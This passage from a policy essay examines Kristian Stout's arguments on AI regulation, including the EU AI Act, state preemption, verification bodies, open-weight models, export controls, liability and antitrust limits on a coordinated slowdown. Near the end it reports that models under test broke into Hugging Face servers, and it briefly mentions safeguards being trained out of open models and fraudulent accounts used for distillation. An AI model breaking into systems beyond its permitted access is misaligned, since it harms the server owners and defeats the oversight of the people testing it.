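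He wrote that a court applies the formula to one party's conduct in one case, while the Act presumes risk wherever a large model operates. The Act's numerical test supports his point, because it presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. That count is easier to check than the probability or size of any harm, but it measures neither. A developer can, however, contest the presumption.

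The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay shows how hard the Act is to put into practice, but it leaves the risk tiers in place.

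### The accountability filing

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked how to hold AI developers accountable, including through audits. ICLE answered on 12 June with comments by Stout, Brian Albrecht, Mikolaj Barczentewicz, Eric Fruits, Manne and Julian Morris.

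The filing lists Stout first and the others alphabetically, so he probably led the work, but the list doesn't show who wrote which part. Writing on Truth on the Market in February 2022, a year before Stout's first post on AI, Barczentewicz criticised the AI Act's broad definition of AI. The filing cites him on that point, so much of the overaggregation argument may come from him.

The six wanted agencies to begin with existing law and add rules only for harms it doesn't cover. They compared AI to cameras, since the law punishes secret filming but doesn't set up an accountability system for all cameras. They thought victims of deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or recordings of a person, could already sue for defamation or emotional distress. But a right to sue does little for victims who can't identify the person responsible, a problem Manne and Stout had themselves stressed in their plan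 for platforms. Congress evidently thought existing law was not enough, and in 2025 it ordered platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request.

Stout and his colleagues cited the NTIA's own warning that a narrow audit can give false assurance. They also doubted that developers could explain how a large model reaches a particular answer, and thought that strictly requiring them to do so might effectively outlaw advanced machine learning. If regulators insisted on transparency, Stout and his colleagues preferred that developers disclose how they build a system and what goes into it, though they expected even this to achieve little.

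They opposed ex ante licensing more firmly, though they accepted that it might suit narrow uses such as military weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed licensing to the Senate that May. Suppose a rule adds $2 per unit to small competitors' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. If the small firms set the market price, the dominant firm can charge up to $2 more and earn up to $1 more per unit. This is a sound reason to distrust an incumbent's request for regulation, but it doesn't show that the risk is small or that a licence would fail to reduce it.

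Instead, they suggested that the NTIA study a strict-liability or product-liability system that would make developers liable when their products malfunction. An openly strict rule avoids the objection Manne and Stout had raised in the LabMD case, though, as with any liability rule, a company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets.

The authors called the AI systems of the time "essentially just advanced prediction engines", far from artificial general intelligence, and described talk of extinction as irresponsible. They conceded that progress might require them to reconsider. AI systems are now far more capable than those of 2023, so by the authors' own standard the question of extinction risk is open again.

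The NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. In its March 2024 report, it recommended independent audits and regulatory inspections for high-risk AI, guidelines for auditors and better disclosure. The agency disagreed with ICLE about required audits, but its recommendation to work on how existing liability rules apply to AI was closer to ICLE's position.

Stout expressed a similar view in remarks to the legal news service Law.com, which ICLE's *Kristian Stout on the Biden Administration's Approach to AI* reproduces. He said the administration was trying to "gently coerce" large technology companies into promising that their products would be safe before release. He called the idea that AI is about to end the world "totally not a useful thing to think about", but treated fraud and police use of facial recognition as real concerns. He also thought that anxieties about technology companies had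 been building for 10 or 15 years, and that AI had become a focus for them.

### A pause on state laws

By 2025 he had turned to the American states, where legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. A House committee proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Stout (2025) supported the idea in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, an article for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group. He repeated that AI was too varied to regulate as one thing, and argued that existing law on fraud, discrimination and product liability would still apply during the pause. He considered existential risks a matter for Congress.

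He argued mainly that compliance costs burden a start-up more than a large company, because both need much the same legal analysis. He added that the costs multiply across states because a national company has to meet the strictest requirement in each area. But if following the strictest rule satisfies every state, the company has only one standard to meet. Costs multiply when the rules conflict or when each state requires its own paperwork, and he did not estimate how often AI laws would do either.

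The figures he took from other sources don't measure the cost of AI regulation. The $98–112 billion a year he cited for privacy law is a projection of what a patchwork of 50 state laws could cost. He also cited a study in which regulation acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.4%, but it examined French labour rules that apply to companies with at least 50 employees.

His historical model was a 2004 law that restricted federal safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft while the industry gained experience. Stout credited the restriction with helping companies such as SpaceX develop. But people on board had to accept the risk in writing, and the government still licensed launches to protect everyone else. Many people whom AI could harm, such as rejected job applicants or victims of voice cloning, never agreed to take part.

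He also argued that waiting has "option value", because regulators will know more later and a premature rule may do lasting damage. This argument is persuasive when the harms of waiting are small or reversible, but otherwise the same reasoning can favour acting early.

ICLE then published *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*, an unsigned brief that refers readers to Stout's article. The brief warned that Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI could cover basic spreadsheets. The law exempts spreadsheets unless they make or substantially contribute to an important decision, such as whether someone gets a loan. This exemption fits the principle in Stout's policing example, that the law should focus on what people do with a tool.

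The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said it wasn't the best place for the measure. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, quoted Stout's warning about a patchwork and judged that a separate bill was unlikely to get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. That December, President Trump ordered a review of state AI laws. The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* welcomed the order but concluded that Congress would still have to act.

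## His AI policy essays of 2026

Stout's AI posts of 2026 range from shopping agents to laptop memory, but in most of them he asks which part of an AI system a rule should apply to. An AI product depends on electricity, chips, data centres, a trained model and the application people use. *Stack Wars*, a Truth on the Market post, contrasts this layered industry with the familiar story of a technology firm that starts in a garage with one inventor, one product and one market. Stout wants policymakers to focus on the point where people get access to a model and use it, which he calls the capability layer, a term he borrows from Anthropic.

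### Verification and customer checks

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) accepted that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and asked what the risk attaches to. He was responding to a post by Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, on how to reconcile the case against broad ex ante regulation with the dangers that highly capable systems pose in hacking and biology. Stout returned to his overaggregation argument, worrying that if "AI" counts as a single thing, a danger in any part of it can justify control of the whole.

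His main target was the independent verification organization, a licensed private body that would certify whether AI systems meet safety goals set by government. Developers would volunteer for certification in return for a better reputation and, in some versions of the proposal, a safe harbour (protection from certain lawsuits).

Stout argued that the scheme is less private than it looks because verifiers need licences, access to company secrets, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. In his view, the state therefore runs an enforcement system through intermediaries. He is right about the licences. But a company that wants a certificate can agree by contract to open its records, as companies do for financial auditors, so the verifiers may need less state power than he suggests.

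He also objected that companies would pay their own inspectors, and compared this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they overrated before the 2008 financial crisis. A different payment system can reduce this conflict of interest. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to Indian factories, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. However, those auditors had a fixed legal limit to measure against, and AI safety has few agreed measures of that kind.

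His most basic objection was that verifiers would assess whole systems, and reassess them after changes, even though misuse depends on particular capabilities and who has access to them. A model that writes poetry and finds software flaws is dangerous only because it can find the flaws. But someone has to test the model to discover that ability, and Stout doesn't say who. A developer testing its own model would have a worse conflict of interest than a verifier it pays.

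Supporters of verification point to the shortage of expertise in government and the slowness of legislation. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set the outcomes they want and let licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to achieve them. Ball himself proposed a voluntary version in 2025 that would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Stout granted that such a system could draw on outside expertise without dictating how companies design their products, and that in simulations verification seemed to push firms to deal with underlying problems. His own plan for platforms also gave companies legal protection for following certified standards, but it did not use private inspectors.

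As an alternative, Stout suggested that providers could watch for unusual patterns of use and might have to verify customers' identities before granting access to the most sensitive capabilities, much as banks do before opening accounts. A security company could then use a model to search for flaws in its clients' software, while an anonymous buyer could not. He called this "at least worth considering" and admitted that it raises its own concerns. One is that people who can open bank accounts in false names can do the same with AI accounts.

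### Open-weight models and Dean Ball

By July, Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and Stout was disputing his views on open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, modify and run. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated about level with the best public models of early 2026. Ball argued that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones. He also predicted that a world dominated by open models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

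In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) replied that parts of the model business are becoming a commodity, meaning that competing products are so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. How far this goes depends on the task. A free model may be good enough to sort email, but an expensive one may cost less overall on a hard programming job if the free model keeps failing. American companies could therefore keep their customers by offering lower costs or models better suited to the task, even if rivals copied their models.

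He added that a good that anyone can use freely doesn't have to come from the state. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, and private companies built Android and much of the cloud business on Linux. When one layer becomes cheap, demand grows for the products that go with it, and companies can make money from those products.

Stout thought Ball had contradicted himself. In Stout's view, free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and if customers stop paying, the best models weren't worth the premium. This argument overlooks the cost of development. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion to train a model and earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until a free equivalent appears. The lab makes $3 billion if that takes nine months but loses $2 billion if it takes four, even though customers valued the model highly the whole time.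 A shorter lead can therefore discourage investment even when the best models are valuable, as Ball claimed. ICLE's brief in the Gilead case rested on a similar concern about the incentive to invent. Whether open models have shortened the lead that much is an empirical question, but Stout's estimate that it is now quarters rather than years makes Ball's worry more plausible.

He gave more weight to the complaint that China is dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices that harm another country's industry. But he thought the claim "nearly defeats itself" when the product is free. In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss to weaken its competitors, then raises prices to recover its losses. A lab that has given its model away can hardly do that, because people can keep using the copies they have.

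This argument works well under antitrust law, which requires a realistic prospect of recovering the losses. American dumping law has no such requirement, so the argument doesn't settle the trade complaint. A Chinese company could also recover its losses elsewhere, for instance if free models led the world to buy Chinese chips and cloud services. Stout himself calls that outcome the greater long-term risk, and he used Linux to illustrate the same strategy.

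### Export controls

Six days after the release of K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. He also said the company had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Stout pointed out that the accusations concerned fraudulent access and restricted chips, and that banning open models would address neither.

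He had already criticised export controls in *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, published in Truth on the Market, writing that AI was starting to resemble malware more than uranium because it is hard to contain and easy to adapt. In July he cited research on a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. The controls reduced imports of the targeted goods at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. Model files are even harder to control than machinery, because copying them costs almost nothing.

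Stout concedes that controls can gain time, and a short delay may matter a good deal when models improve this quickly. The accusation against Moonshot also supports both sides. If it is true, restricted chips got past the controls, but a leading Chinese lab still needed them.

His legal argument against a ban on open models is stronger. The Entity List, an export blacklist, restricts what American firms may supply to a company but doesn't stop anyone from downloading that company's model. The main sanctions statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

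### What a provider can see

If neither the chips nor the model files are good places to intervene, the remaining option is the companies that sell access to models, which Stout suggests "may be the least-cost avoiders". Most of this access runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The provider can see who opens accounts, how they pay and what they ask long before a regulator could.

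His example is Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, had harvested more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might look like ordinary use to anyone who saw only one account. The provider can compare thousands of accounts and notice that they behave alike, so the example supports Stout's claim that the provider is best placed to act. It also shows that a determined customer can extract a great deal even when the provider has strong reasons to stop it.

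Distillation is a favourable case for the argument because the provider can see the copying and is harmed by it. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer has no accounts to monitor. The developer can build in safeguards before release, but users can often remove them with further training. Companies that host open models could monitor their customers, but a criminal with suitable hardware can run the model without using a host.

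Stout proposes strengthening the defence. He argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that free models running locally could detect fraudulent emails and check security logs at much lower cost. In his view, this is partly why the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, released defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

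Better defences matter because attackers could use cheap open models, or illicitly resold access to other models. Providers might catch the resellers, but they can't see the private use of open models. If ordinary security practice, such as installing updates promptly, would stop most of the resulting attacks, the potential victims may often be the least-cost avoiders. But small clinics and town councils may lack the staff for this, and the argument doesn't apply to biological weapons, because people can't protect themselves from those by installing an update.

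A provider that is well placed to act shouldn't necessarily pay for all the harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) presents a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which a provider sells the same service to productive users, attackers and defenders. Liability can raise the price all users pay and shut out some productive users, while compensation gives victims less reason to defend themselves. Gans finds that when access to cybersecurity tools is fixed, a monopoly provider should sometimes bear part of the liability but never all of it, provided the service is worth offering. Stout doesn't say what should happen to a provider that fails to prevent misuse, although he detailed such consequences for platforms.

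### Narrow rules or regulation in advance

Stout generally prefers clear, enforceable rules against specific kinds of misuse, with companies free to operate within them. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2026 that tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, is inadequate for frontier AI and that regulation is needed to address risks before harm occurs. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, agreed that current law is inadequate but wanted to change liability law so that companies would be liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

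In a 2024 article, Weil had suggested that courts award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a disaster. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of harm in circumstances that carried a one in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in losses, far more than the company could pay. A court would add the expected loss of $100 million to the award, so the company would have to pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. The proposal keeps the advantages of ex post enforcement, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, and the approach works only if smaller accidents come first.

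The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp disputes the view that existing law can deal with dangerous AI. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) wrote that if enforcement after the fact really worked, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for building codes and electrical products. Stout could reply that engineers understand wiring far better than anyone understands large models, and that a standard written too early may lock in a mistake. That reply is stronger for ordinary errors than for disasters that nobody could reverse or pay for.

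Rules about misuse also assume that somebody misuses the system. Stout wanted labs to secure their own systems before asking for limits on open models, and he cited OpenAI's disclosure in July that models under test had broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customer checks don't address dangers that arise inside a lab before a model has customers. For those dangers, the only access worth monitoring is the lab's own, and an outsider would need permission or legal authority to monitor it.

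An existing statute can be hard to apply to AI even when the stakes are low. Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against computer break-ins, over a shopping agent that browses Amazon and buys goods for its users. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, reasoning that the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states heard the case that summer. Stout published a post on the day of the hearing and called the question novel. A 2016 decision by the same court helps Amazon, because it held that users' consent wasn't enough once Facebook had told another company to stay out.

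### The antitrust problem with slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had become so fast that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

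Stout replied in *Tap Your Own Brakes*. He accepted that labs may have good reasons to slow down, but wrote that the antitrust question begins "when they all reach for the same pedal". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that delays a model on its own makes no agreement, and customers who dislike the delay can go to a competitor. If all the leading labs agree to delay, those customers have no better alternative, and each lab saves money on development without losing business. Courts treat competitors' agreements to limit output much like price-fixing agreements.

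A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. The labs can still share test methods or warn each other about security flaws with less legal risk, since neither requires anyone to hold back a product. Similar public statements by the labs don't prove an agreement, though private talks about release dates might.

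The case for an exemption is that a lab that slows down alone may fall too far behind. Suppose two labs each value their position at 8 if both slow down and at 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 8. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies described this kind of pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) added the fear that China would take the lead if American labs held back.

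Two companies deciding whether to cut prices can face the same numbers, and an agreement to keep prices up would help both at their customers' expense. The numbers show why the labs would want an agreement but not whether the public would gain from it, which depends on how much danger the slowdown prevents and how many benefits it delays. Competition also does not always make companies hurry. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, shows that an advantage from being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

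Felstead makes a more limited case in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even cooperation that plainly helps the public, such as joint safety testing, and that policy could allow such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he argues that policymakers already have the tools to do this. A coordinated pause is harder to allow, and he warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one.

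Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's call for an exemption as a ruse. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or requires clearer guidance from the agencies. Guidance would help with testing and information sharing, but it would give less protection to an agreement to slow development, because private parties can sue under the Sherman Act for three times their losses whatever the agencies advise.

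Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. Without a law or an exemption, a lab that wants to slow down has to do it alone and accept the loss of business. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stout had described Amodei's September plan as calling for embedded outsiders. If they monitored models continuously, that would come close to the whole-system oversight Stout had opposed in May.
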